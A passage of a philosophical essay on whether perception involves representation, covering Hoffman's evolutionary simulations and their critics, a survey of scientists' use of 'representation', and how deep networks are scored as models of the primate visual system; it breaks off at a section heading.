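Donald Hoffman goes further and argues that natural selection generally works against accurate perception. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) tested this idea with games between simulated agents. In the simplest game there are three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. Two agents take turns choosing a territory, and those that earn more leave more offspring. "Truth" agents see the exact amounts. "Simple" agents see a territory as green if it has more food than a fixed threshold and as red otherwise, and they choose a green one at random if they can.

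For a simple agent that chooses first, the best boundary is 100/√3, or about 58. All three territories will then be red with a probability of 0.58³, or about 0.195. Green territories have 79.5 units on average and red ones 29.5, so the agent can expect:

0.805 × 79.5 + 0.195 × 29.5 ≈ 69.7

A truth agent that chose first would always get the best territory, which has 75.5 units of food on average. But the game deducts food for each bit of information an agent uses. A truth agent needs about 20 bits to distinguish 100 amounts in three territories, whereas a simple agent uses only 3. If the deduction is half a unit per bit, the truth agent keeps 65.5 units and the simple agent 68.2. Simple agents also have less to look at, so Mark and colleagues let them choose first, and truth agents died out for most positions of the boundary.

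Truth agents lose this game because seeing in detail takes more time and energy. The simple agents' colours are coarse but still follow the order of the amounts of food, since every green territory has more than every red one. Mark and colleagues therefore devised a second game to test whether agents could do well without even this much accuracy.

In the second game, the payoff is highest for 50 units and falls off on both sides, as it might for salt or water. If 50 units are worth 100 points, then 30 or 70 are worth about 61, and 10 or 90 about 14. There are two kinds of agent, and each sees the amounts in three colours. The "critical realist" has to use each colour for one unbroken range of amounts. It can use one colour for the middle range, but the other two then fall on either side, where they signal much the same payoffs. The "interface" agent can use the same colour for amounts that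 are far apart. It can see 50 as green, 30 and 70 as yellow, and 10 and 90 as red, so its colours distinguish three levels of payoff.

Interface agents drove the critical realists to extinction. They also eliminated the truth agents once information cost more than about 4.3 per cent of what truth agents could expect to earn. With 30 territories, this threshold fell to 2.8 per cent. But when information was free, truth agents earned the most, averaging 63.4 points in games against their own kind, compared with 61.8 for interface agents and 60.2 for critical realists.

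The interface agents succeed because of two assumptions. They beat truth agents because acquiring information lowers an agent's payoff, and they beat critical realists because agents can see only a few colours and there is only one payoff function, which rises and then falls. Hoffman and colleagues agree that accurate strategies have a chance if more of a resource is always better, but they think this is rare in nature, because animals have to keep so many quantities within limits. They compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen helps someone edit a file, although the file isn't blue or in the corner. They think physical objects, and even space and time, may be like icons.

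A later paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, proves that a strategy that maximises expected payoff does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. This result undermines the view that vision aims at accuracy less than it sounds. An expected payoff is the average payoff across possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. An animal could compute it from a posterior without settling on one estimate, and Rescorla would say that such a posterior also represents the world.

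### One way of seeing for many tasks

Several replies to Hoffman object that these games are too simple. Martínez argues in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that Hoffman's conclusion holds only in an extremely impoverished setting. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. add changes in the environment to the model and find that agents with at least partly accurate vision then do better.

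*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) changes the number of tasks that perception must serve. It gives the example of a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. An interface that made fresh and very salty pools look alike could work well for laying eggs. But if the frog's best food lives in fresh water, the same interface will prevent it from telling which of those pools contain the food.

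In Berke and colleagues' simulations, agents saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents whose strategies for assigning colours to amounts were random. In every generation, the agents made 100 choices, each from between 2 and 11 options. An agent knew which payoff function applied to each choice and picked the colour with the higher expected payoff. Each agent then left offspring in proportion to its total earnings, with occasional mutations. The researchers counted a strategy as veridical if all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones, or the reverse. About 1 per cent of possible strategies meet this condition.

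With a single payoff function, a veridical strategy was the most common one after 1,500 generations in 8 per cent of simulations. That share rose to 12 per cent with five payoff functions, more than 50 per cent with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. The number of payoff functions mattered less when they were very different from each other. With just two that overlapped by about 10 per cent, a veridical strategy was the most common in every simulation, and with two that overlapped by about half, it was the most common in 91 per cent.

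This result depends on the assumption that an agent's colours stay the same when its task changes. If the frog's pools looked different when it was hungry than when it was ready to lay eggs, it could have a separate interface for each task. Berke and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that what we see seems largely unaffected by what we want or know, as when the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after we have measured them. They admit that this view is controversial. They also note that an agent that could perceive more dimensions than it had tasks might reserve a dimension for each task. Hoffman's account may therefore suit a beetle with few goals, but it looks less plausible for people, who might use the same branch as firewood, a walking stick or a flagpole.

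Both sets of simulations use "veridical" to mean that perceptions preserve the order of things in the world. Preserving order is different from having an accuracy condition or meeting one. A clock that is an hour fast preserves the order of events but always shows the wrong time. Conversely, an interface agent that sees 50 units as green could be accurate if green represents "a good amount". So Hoffman's agents may be accurate about payoffs but not about quantities. Cohen also thinks that Hoffman's case rests on misapprehensions, in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015). Berke and colleagues list Cohen among those who object to the case's treatment of veridicality.

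Hoffman's conclusion can therefore be read in two ways. If our perceptions are false about objects and space, they have accuracy conditions that are not met, which is compatible with Burge's argument that they represent. If they are like icons, whose colours don't represent the colours of files, they may have no such conditions. The second reading would be a problem for Burge's argument, but the simulations give no reason to prefer it, since they measure only how successful different mappings from amounts to colours are.

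### Conditions of appropriateness

Springle suggests another way for perceptual states to succeed or fail. On this proposal, a perceptual state presents the perceiver with a possible action, and is appropriate if performing that action would satisfy the need it serves. For example, a toad's visual state that calls for snapping is appropriate if snapping would feed the toad. A state can be accurate without being appropriate, and the reverse is also possible. If the toad sees a poisonous fly as a fly, its state is accurate but inappropriate. If it sees a nutritious pellet as a fly, its state is inaccurate but appropriate.

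Springle's best evidence comes from research on frogs and toads. Burge counts frogs as perceivers because they have constancies and can locate their prey. But Karen Neander, who reviewed this research, found that scientists rarely discuss the content of a neuron's activity or say that it is in error about anything. They do discuss whether a response is appropriate. So Burge's account does not match the practice of a successful science.

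The proposal fits research on human vision less well. When people in Ernst and Banks's experiment judged which ridge was taller, neither answer met a need of theirs better than the other. The same perceived height can also guide several actions, such as stepping over an object, gripping it or putting it on a shelf. One could list a separate instruction for each action, but the perceived height would explain why they all go wrong together when someone misperceives it. A state with an appropriateness condition can still be right or wrong in its own way, and Springle thinks Burge's form of argument might support this kind of representation even if it fails for accuracy.

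### Does Burge describe mainstream psychology?

Burge's critics don't all favour unorthodox theories. Ganson and colleagues agree that successful explanations in psychology are the best guide to the nature of perception. But they argue that Burge misdescribes mainstream psychology, which they think supports his view no more than it supports rivals that treat perception as a relation to things in the world. They also reject his "distance constancy" and argue that constancies, the problem of underdetermination and perception aren't related in the way he claims.

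One of Ganson and colleagues' examples is convergence, the inward turn of the eyes towards a near object, which Burge regards as a clear case of perceiving distance. If someone's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart and their lines of sight meet straight ahead at an angle of 7.4 degrees, they meet about 50 centimetres away. The visual system can calculate this distance from the positions of the eyes without assuming anything about the environment. Burge replies that there may be no object where the lines meet, so the visual system can still be fooled. Ganson and colleagues answer that convergence only has to find the distance of that point, which the angles are enough to determine. They seem right, as long as the eyes' positions are available.

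Their second example is a fruit fly, which turns in the direction the scene around it moves. When the fly turns left, the scene shifts to the right across its eyes. If it responded to that shift too, it would turn back, and so on without end. The fly can avoid this by subtracting its own movement. If it turns 10 degrees to the left and the scene shifts 10 degrees to the right, nothing outside has moved. This gives the fly a kind of direction constancy, but the calculation is simple, and Burge would probably call it computation without representation. He would then have to say that some direction constancies are not genuine, and Ganson and colleagues find no basis for that in psychology.

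Ganson and colleagues also question whether having perceptual constancies means that the content of an animal's visual states explains its behaviour. Following Dretske, they describe a rat that learns that white walls lead to treats. The rat follows white walls because they indicate food, and would stop if they no longer did. A thermostat, by contrast, responds to the bending of a metal strip, and would continue to do so even if the bending no longer indicated the temperature. An animal with size constancy might have an unalterable instinct to flee from anything it sees as large. It would flee even if that visual state came to indicate something harmless. They conclude that the state's content doesn't explain the behaviour, despite the constancy.

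This is a good objection to the claim that every constancy brings indispensable content. It is weaker against Burge's main examples, in which psychologists try to explain how someone comes to see a surface as pale, not why an animal flees. People's responses to what they see are also flexible, so by Dretske's own test the contents of human vision could still matter.

Ganson and colleagues add in a note that most psychologists who call sensory states "representations" probably use the word in a sense that would also apply to a thermostat. They offer no evidence for this, but a later survey provides some.

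### What researchers mean by "representation"

For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) sent 14,338 emails to researchers and advertised their survey online. They analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers from among the 736 people who completed it. A large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations.

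The main part of the survey described experiments in which part of someone's brain responded to pictures, such as faces. Participants rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). They had to say whether the brain activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. Four studies varied the details:

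| What the study examined | What neuroscientists and psychologists answered about "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | No detectable difference |
| A response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when the area responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
| A mere correlation, or a role in a larger network | No detectable difference |
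| An area for faces that responds once to a house | Unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them. Their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and most individual answers were also near the middle. Philosophers were less reluctant than the scientists to call the response to the house an error.

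Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept of representation is imprecise, and that the field should either reform it or give it up. In an earlier survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) also starts from the lack of an agreed account of what it is for a nervous system to represent something, but adds that this hasn't held research back.

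The survey is evidence against the view that scientists commit themselves to accuracy conditions by using the word "representation". Burge and Rescorla don't hold that view, and a careful reader of Burge might have given the same answers as the scientists, because the studies described correlations between brain activity and pictures, sometimes with a role in a network, and didn't mention constancies. Burge would call this registration. Even the single response to a house is an error only if the brain area represents faces rather than whatever shapes drive it. The sample was also self-selected and covered neuroscience and psychology in general, so it may not reflect the views of people who build models of vision.

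Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the survey, objects more broadly that the survey tested how scientists sort brain activity into representations and everything else, when a concept can be useful in science without sorting things. Engineers model traffic as a fluid, but would presumably hesitate if asked whether traffic is a fluid. Richmond would rather find out what scientists can predict or explain by describing something as a representation. That is a better test of the claim that vision science needs accuracy conditions. But the comparison with traffic is awkward for Burge and Rescorla, because the fluid model works although traffic isn't a fluid. If "representation" is useful in the same way, its usefulness is no reason to believe that representations exist.

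### Does the disagreement defeat the argument?

Scientists who disagree about what vision is for may still explain particular perceptions in the same way. How much their disagreement matters therefore depends on whether the case for perceptual representation requires a claim about vision's purpose.

Burge's version does need one, as Springle stresses. He can't treat it as settled that vision has the function of representing while active-vision researchers and others dispute it. He needs to show that explanations of constancy require that function, whatever those researchers say, but the fruit fly and toad examples suggest that some of these explanations don't.

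Disagreement about whether vision aims at accuracy is less of a problem for Rescorla's version, because someone who thinks perception exists to guide action could accept the whole model of dead reckoning. The model would still explain the overshoot by an underestimate of speed.

The disagreement therefore limits the argument more than it defeats it. Explanations of the surveillance camera, the fruit fly and perhaps the sense of temperature seem to need no accuracy conditions, and Marr himself thought that flies manage with very little objective information. So the argument has to rest on particular research programmes, such as those on lightness, cue combination and motion illusions. This falls short of the general line Burge hopes to draw between perception and mere sensing. But if even one of these programmes needs accuracy conditions, realists about science have a reason to believe that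 some perceptual states have them.

A theory that puts action first would have to explain the same results equally well to remove that reason. For example, it would have to predict that a faint, thin rhombus will seem to move diagonally and a fat one horizontally, without assuming that the viewer estimates how the rhombus is moving.

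## What do deep networks explain about the primate visual system?

Marr and the Bayesian modellers first wrote down what they thought vision computes, then compared the results with what people see. Many vision scientists now instead train an artificial network on a task such as naming the objects in photographs, then check how closely activity inside the network matches activity in a brain. They don't have to decide in advance which features of an image matter, because training finds features that work for the task.

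Most of this research concerns the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. It runs from the first visual area of the cortex, V1, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. A deep network is also a chain, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by a set of weights, adds the results and typically replaces a negative total with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for object recognition is lower when the network gives more probability to the right label.

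### How researchers score a network against a brain

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. Researchers train a network, often on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and then freeze its weights. Next they show the network images for which they have brain recordings. In one widely used dataset, two macaques saw 3,200 images about 50 times each while electrodes recorded from V4 and IT.

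The third step connects the two sets of activity. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the activity in a layer:

ŷ(x) = W z(x) + b

Here x is an image, z(x) is the list of activities it produces in the layer, and ŷ(x) is the list of predicted responses. W contains a row of weights for each neuron, and b contains each neuron's baseline. Researchers choose W and b to make this total as small as possible over a set of training images:

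Σ ‖y(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + α‖W‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the recorded responses, y(x), and the predicted ones. The second penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. Suppose a single unit has activities of −1, 0 and 1 for three images, and a neuron's responses to them are 10 below its average, at its average, and 10 above it. The best weight is 20 / (2 + α), which is 10 without a penalty and 5 if α is 2.

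The penalty is necessary because there are far more weights than images. Gokce and colleagues compress each layer to 30,000 numbers, but the macaque dataset has only 2,880 training images. Countless sets of weights would fit those recordings perfectly, including their noise, and most would poorly predict responses to new images. Researchers choose α by holding back some of the training images and finding which value gives the best predictions for them. They choose the layer for each brain area in a similar way.

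Finally, they predict the responses to images not used in the fitting and correlate the predictions with the recordings. This correlation, corrected for noise, is the network's neural predictivity.

The correction is needed because a neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. Suppose the differences between images give a neuron's responses a variance of 64, and noise adds 36 even after averaging over repeats. A perfect model of the neuron would correlate with the recordings at only √(64/100), or 0.8, a limit called the noise ceiling. Dividing by it turns a raw correlation of 0.6 into a score of 0.75. In the datasets that Gokce and colleagues used, the average ceiling ranged from 0.30 for one set of scalp recordings to 0.98 for electrodes in macaques. When the ceiling is low, a small error in estimating it can change the score substantially. A raw correlation of 0.15 becomes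 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.30, but 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.25.

### Bigger networks, more recordings

Daniel Yamins and colleagues introduced this approach in 2014. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts their main finding, that a network trained only to classify objects predicted activity in IT better than one trained directly on the neural recordings. Networks that classified objects more accurately also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.87 in a plot from the work that Lindsey reproduces in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*. Many researchers concluded that the demands of object recognition had shaped the ventral stream, and hoped that progress in artificial intelligence would bring better models of the brain.

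That hope has faded. Gokce and colleagues tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets, which came from electrodes in macaques and from brain scans and scalp recordings in people. More training data and larger networks improved the scores, but by less and less. The curves they fitted have roughly this form, where X is the amount of training data and E is the score at which the curve levels off:

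score = E − A × X^(−α)

The α in this formula is a different quantity from the penalty in the regression. If E is 0.6 and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in data halves the remaining distance to 0.6, so a network might go from 0.40 to 0.50 and then to 0.55. The network's design made a large difference with little training data but much less with a lot. CORnet-S, whose design borrows from biology, did well after very little training, but other networks caught up.

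Additional training on brain recordings helped slightly, raising one network's average score from 0.529 to 0.535, but it lowered the network's accuracy at classifying objects from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the regression. Each doubling of the number of images added about the same amount to the score, and in four of the datasets there was no sign of a limit below a perfect score.

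These last gains are useful for predicting brain activity, but the network was frozen throughout. Its score rose because the researchers found better weights for mapping its activity to brain activity. A score therefore measures a network together with its mapping, and a low score may only mean that the researchers had too few recordings to fit the mapping well.

Linsley and colleagues report that on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they match neural and behavioural data, networks got better at predicting IT until they classified about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. At that point they explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have since scored lower. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of publicly available networks themselves. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy and four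 surpassed it, but one of those four, released in 2023, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

Gokce and colleagues didn't find this decline. Their more accurate networks still tended to have slightly higher scores. The results may differ because Linsley and colleagues traced the best neural score at each level of accuracy on particular sets of recordings from IT, whereas Gokce and colleagues averaged over many brain areas and kinds of recording. On either result, improving a network's object recognition is no longer a reliable way to make it a better model of the brain.

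### Textures, backgrounds and objects

One explanation is that the most accurate networks rely on features that primates don't use. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of photographs that were most useful for recognising the objects in them, then worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, these pixels matched the marked regions more closely up to a point, then less closely. The most accurate networks made more use of background textures, overall image statistics and written labels in the photographs. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the regions people had marked, the networks predicted IT responses better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks because the researchers changed the features themselves.

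Networks might also predict brain activity well for reasons that have little to do with recognising objects. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, recorded scalp signals from 57 people who saw 200 photographs in three versions. One was the original, one showed only the object, and one kept the photograph's textures but scrambled them so that no object was recognisable. The researchers gave the same images to five networks. When people looked at the originals, network activity from the originals predicted their brain signals only marginally better than activity from the scrambled versions did. Brain signals and network activity matched most closely when both came from the scrambled versions.

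*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. It points out that scientists have widely taken a network's ability to predict neural responses as evidence that networks and brains recognise objects by the same computations, although networks that recognise objects better don't reliably predict neural responses better.

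Loke and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, but they have limits. The researchers used a network to make the scrambled images, so the images may preserve exactly what such networks extract. Scalp signals also combine activity from many brain areas. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* interprets such signals differently, as mostly reflecting how the brain divides a scene into parts. In that work too, the layers specialised for categorising objects predicted the signals less well than earlier layers did.

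Networks and people can also both be sensitive to texture without treating textures the same way. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, found no connection between a network's Brain-Score and how closely its texture representations matched human perception.

Some evidence suggests that networks and IT share more than texture. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the activity of 162 networks into a small number of dimensions and looked for those that recurred across networks. The shared dimensions depended more on what an image shows than the network-specific ones did. Networks with more shared dimensions better predicted both IT activity in macaques and people's judgements of which objects are similar.

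### Networks with equal scores

Another problem is that very different networks get the same score. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reported that networks of many designs predicted human IT equally well after training and fitting. They can't all work exactly as the brain does, so the score must leave out some of their differences.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, propose a stricter test, based on how each area relates to the others. Activity in one person's V1 corresponds closely to activity in another person's V1, less closely to V2, and still less to later areas. Suppose V1's scores against four successive areas, starting with V1 itself, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If a network layer is a good model of V1, its scores against the same areas should fall off in a similar way. The scores of a layer with 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a correlation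 of nearly 1 with the brain's. A layer with 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 matches V1 just as well, but the correlation between its scores and the brain's is 0.

Höfling and colleagues applied this test to 47 networks, using brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. Their main measure checks whether videos that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. These patterns of similarity were very consistent from person to person, but every network matched the brains less closely than the brains matched one another. On ordinary neural predictivity, the best networks did as well as another person's brain or better, so that measure could do little to distinguish them. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained to predict missing parts of videos, had the highest predictivity overall but some of the least brain-like patterns of similarity. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network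 can be a good tool for predicting a brain area without being a good model of how the area works.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found that a network with random weights sometimes scored about as well as a trained one. In those cases, at least, the score can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The researchers used scans from eight people to identify the patterns of activity that recur when a person sees the same images again, and found that the trained and random networks captured these patterns to different degrees.

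The most direct test of a network is to use it to control neurons. Researchers can use a fitted network to work out how to alter an image so that a chosen neuron should fire more or less, then show the image to a monkey. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes sets of images designed to drive a neuron to 11 different rates, some far outside its normal range. Leading networks that had predicted brain activity equally well differed in how well they could drive neurons to the intended rates. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard network with a version trained to resist small, misleading changes to an image. The two predicted neural activity almost equally well, but only the second reliably produced the intended firing rates.

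A regression model can predict a neuron's responses to photographs and still be wrong about new images. Suppose a neuron responds to one feature, and a second feature has the same strength as the first in every photograph. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 then predict the responses equally well. Ridge regression gives 0.5 and 0.5, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for that pair and 1 for the others. If only the second feature rises by 10 units in a new image, the model predicts an increase of 5, but the neuron's response doesn't change. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that images made with networks that failed at control tended to contain added fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images from other networks would work.

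### Does predicting neurons explain vision?

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) based the ranking in *Brain-Score* on the optimistic assumption that the networks most similar to the brain in function will also contain the most similar mechanisms. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend this idea on philosophical grounds. They think a network can explain the ventral stream as an abstract description of its mechanism, one that leaves out the chemistry of neurons but can still run on real images. On this view, the regression has to show that operations in the network are equivalent, at a suitable level of abstraction, to activity in the brain, but it doesn't need to match units with neurons one by one.

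Cao and Yamins also give a reason to expect equivalence. Fewer mechanisms can perform a hard task than an easy one, so if a network and a brain both recognise objects across changes in position, lighting and background, they are more likely to do it in similar ways. This principle fits the early results better than the later ones. Höfling and colleagues suggest that recent networks have found solutions that differ from the brain's, and that the earlier rise in scores may have come from general statistics of natural images that any visual system would pick up. Defenders of the principle could answer that naming objects in photographs is still too easy, since textures and backgrounds offer shortcuts.

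In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that good predictions do not show that a network works the way the visual system does. The images in the datasets were not designed to test which features produce those predictions. In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape, fur and usual surroundings occur together, so a network that uses the fur can predict a neuron that responds to the shape. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments, like those psychologists have run for decades, that change one feature and hold the others constant. They argue that networks account for almost none of the results of such experiments.

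In *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues reply that the critics offer no better model, ignore the public benchmarks and would have researchers build a separate model for each phenomenon. They think a serious model of vision must accept any image as input, as networks can. Schrimpf (2020) had already argued that narrow models, each accurate about one part of a system, don't add up to an account of the whole, and that researchers should test each model on many findings at once. Networks have also succeeded at more than prediction. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), for instance, researchers used them to decide how to stimulate monkeys' brains, and the stimulation changed the monkeys' perceptual behaviour.

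The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that networks will have an important role in modelling vision and deny ever wanting to abandon them. DiCarlo and colleagues are adding new comparisons with human behaviour to Brain-Score. A controlled experiment can become a benchmark, but averaging it with other benchmarks could hide its result. For example, a network that scores 0.9 on nine tests and 0 on a tenth that separates shape from texture averages 0.81, which looks respectable even if the tenth test is the only one that bears on the mechanism.

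After someone watches steady movement in one direction, a stationary object seems displaced in the opposite direction. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, recorded from IT in macaques and found that the position signalled by the neurons shifted in the same way as people's reports, although the image had not changed. Artificial networks encoded the object's position accurately but showed no such shift. Networks that process each image separately could hardly have shown one, since the same image always produces the same activity in them, but networks designed for video, which take in earlier frames, didn't show it either. Adding a transformation based on how IT adapts was enough to produce a similar shift, which suggests that the networks lack a specific process rather than being fundamentally wrong.

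Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that whether the networks explain anything depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Every mismatch between networks and brains is a problem if an explanation must describe causes accurately, but many are tolerable if a simplified model can explain by helping us understand the system. They offer five guidelines for the debate. Researchers should define explanation, specify what they want to explain, state which features of the model they attribute to the brain, ask how much the model explains rather than whether it does, and say what has to be intelligible, and to whom.

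The guideline about which features belong to the brain is especially useful here. Many think that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, though nobody thinks that IT has as many neurons as a layer has units, and few think that the brain learns from a million labelled photographs. The claim about layers can be tested. Colaço and colleagues cite work by Sexton and Love, who replaced a network's own activity with brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas supported object recognition only when they fed it into a late layer. This result counts against matching layers to areas in order, but not against every use of networks as models.

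By this standard, deep networks do explain something about the primate visual system. They show that a long series of simple operations, tuned on natural images, is enough to produce activity from which a weighted sum can recover much of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex's response to a photograph. No model came close to this before 2014. The evidence that the brain goes through the same steps is much weaker, because many different networks predict IT responses about equally well but behave differently when researchers use them to control neurons. The regression is also hard to interpret, because it may assign 30,000 weights to a single neuron and it relates network activity to neural activity without assuming anything about what either represents.

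## Do network explanations carry a commitment to accuracy conditions?

The regression between a network and a brain requires no assumptions about what either represents, but researchers usually go further and say that IT represents objects, that a layer of a network represents textures, or that a network mistook a cat for a dog. Whether saying so commits them to accuracy conditions depends partly on what they are trying to explain.

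A neuroscientist may use a network to explain a brain, for example to work out why cells in IT respond as they do. An engineer may want to explain the network itself, for example why it labelled a photograph of a cat "dog". One of these explanations may commit us to accuracy conditions for the network even if the other doesn't. A computer model of a storm can explain why it rained without containing any water, so a network might help to explain how a brain represents the world without representing anything itself. A network might also have states that are right or wrong about the world even if it worked nothing like a brain.

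Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over networks as models of the brain is about what counts as progress in neuroscience. A researcher who wants only to predict neural activity can ignore content, so any commitment to accuracy conditions has to come from explanations.

Network explanations often mention representation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, describe networks in terms of "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this word can mean a pattern of activity inside the network, which is a vehicle, or a property of the input, such as a curve, which is the vehicle's content. Williams and colleagues hold that explaining a network's behaviour by its features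 means explaining it by representations. But they also note that people in machine learning sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activity a representation. So, as in vision science, the vocabulary alone doesn't show whether an explanation is committed to accuracy conditions. An explanation might still bring them in by matching the network to a brain, by decoding its activity, or by treating it as the product of training for a task.

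### Matching a network to a brain

Suppose Burge is right that some cells in a monkey's brain carry states that represent surfaces, and suppose a layer of a network predicts the activity of these cells perfectly. It would not follow that the layer represents surfaces too, because a model need not share every property of the thing it models. Colaço and colleagues give the example of a model that finds edges by computing the difference between two Gaussian blurs of an image. To say that cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, find edges this way is a further claim.

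Matching the cells' firing rates also does not establish that a layer has the same content as the cells. A file that listed the cells' firing rates for a set of photographs would match them perfectly for those photographs, but it would not see any surfaces.

The match doesn't help anyone argue from the network to the brain either. Someone who thinks the cells only register patterns of light can use the same network, fit the same weights and get the same score as Burge would.

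### Whatever a decoder can read out

Researchers often decide what a brain area or network layer represents by decoding its activity. They train a simple classifier, usually one that takes a weighted sum of the activity, to identify some property of the stimulus. If the classifier succeeds with new stimuli, they say the area or layer represents that property.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, explains why such findings leave content open. A photograph of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates V1. Knowing only this, we could call V1 a detector of landscapes, of edges, or of images on computer screens. Researchers narrow the options by varying the stimulus, but this can take decades. One region of the temporal lobe responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, and many neuroscientists call it the fusiform face area. Gauthier and colleagues found that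 it also responded when bird-watchers looked at birds and car experts looked at cars. Haxby and colleagues could tell from its activity whether someone was looking at a cat, a chair or a pair of scissors, so if an area represents whatever researchers can decode from it, the face area also represents those objects.

Poldrack nevertheless thinks that brains and networks both contain genuine representations. There are far more possible greyscale images with 1.5 million pixels and 256 shades per pixel than there are atoms in the universe. No system could memorise a response to each, so any system that copes with new images must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. This is a good argument that networks contain more than a list of answers. But a state can reflect the structure of the world by varying systematically with it, and Burge would call that registration rather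 than representation.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which researchers speak of representation. At the least demanding level, which is common in machine learning, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. This definition is permissive enough that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, but it lets researchers study the mathematical properties of a layer without arguing over whether it "really" represents.

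This notion gives no principle for identifying misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, so that the person reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system has misrepresented where the object is, yet the visual state depends on the object's position as reliably as it did without the glasses. Suppose three cups stand 10 degrees to the left, straight ahead, and 20 degrees to the right. With positions on the left written as negative numbers, the cups produce states of −10, 0 and 20 in an ordinary viewer, and 10, 0 and −20 in the person with the glasses. A decoder can recover the true positions from either set by learning whether to reverse the sign, so both sets carry the same information, even though only the person with the glasses reaches the wrong way.

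### When many networks agree

If many different networks turned out to have similar internal states, the content of those states might become clearer. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks are converging in this way because they all approximate the structure of a single reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence came from kernel alignment, which measures the extent to which pairs of inputs that produce similar responses in one network also do so in another. They found that alignment increased as networks became larger and more capable, even between networks that handle different kinds of data.

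Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that alignment can't determine what the aligned states represent. They appeal to the problem of the green and white cubes, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If two networks share a state that can be caused by a dog or by a horse in poor light, they are aligned whether the state represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

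In the cups example, the differences between the three states are 10, 20 and 30 for both the ordinary viewer and the person with the prism glasses. A method that compares only these differences would show perfect agreement between the two, even though one sees the cups where they are and the other sees them the wrong way round.

The evidence for convergence has also weakened. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the alignment effects disappeared, although some similarities at a more local level remained. Landau and Keren think a stronger case for representation would have to identify the vehicles in a network, show what later stages do with them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

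### Usable information and information in use

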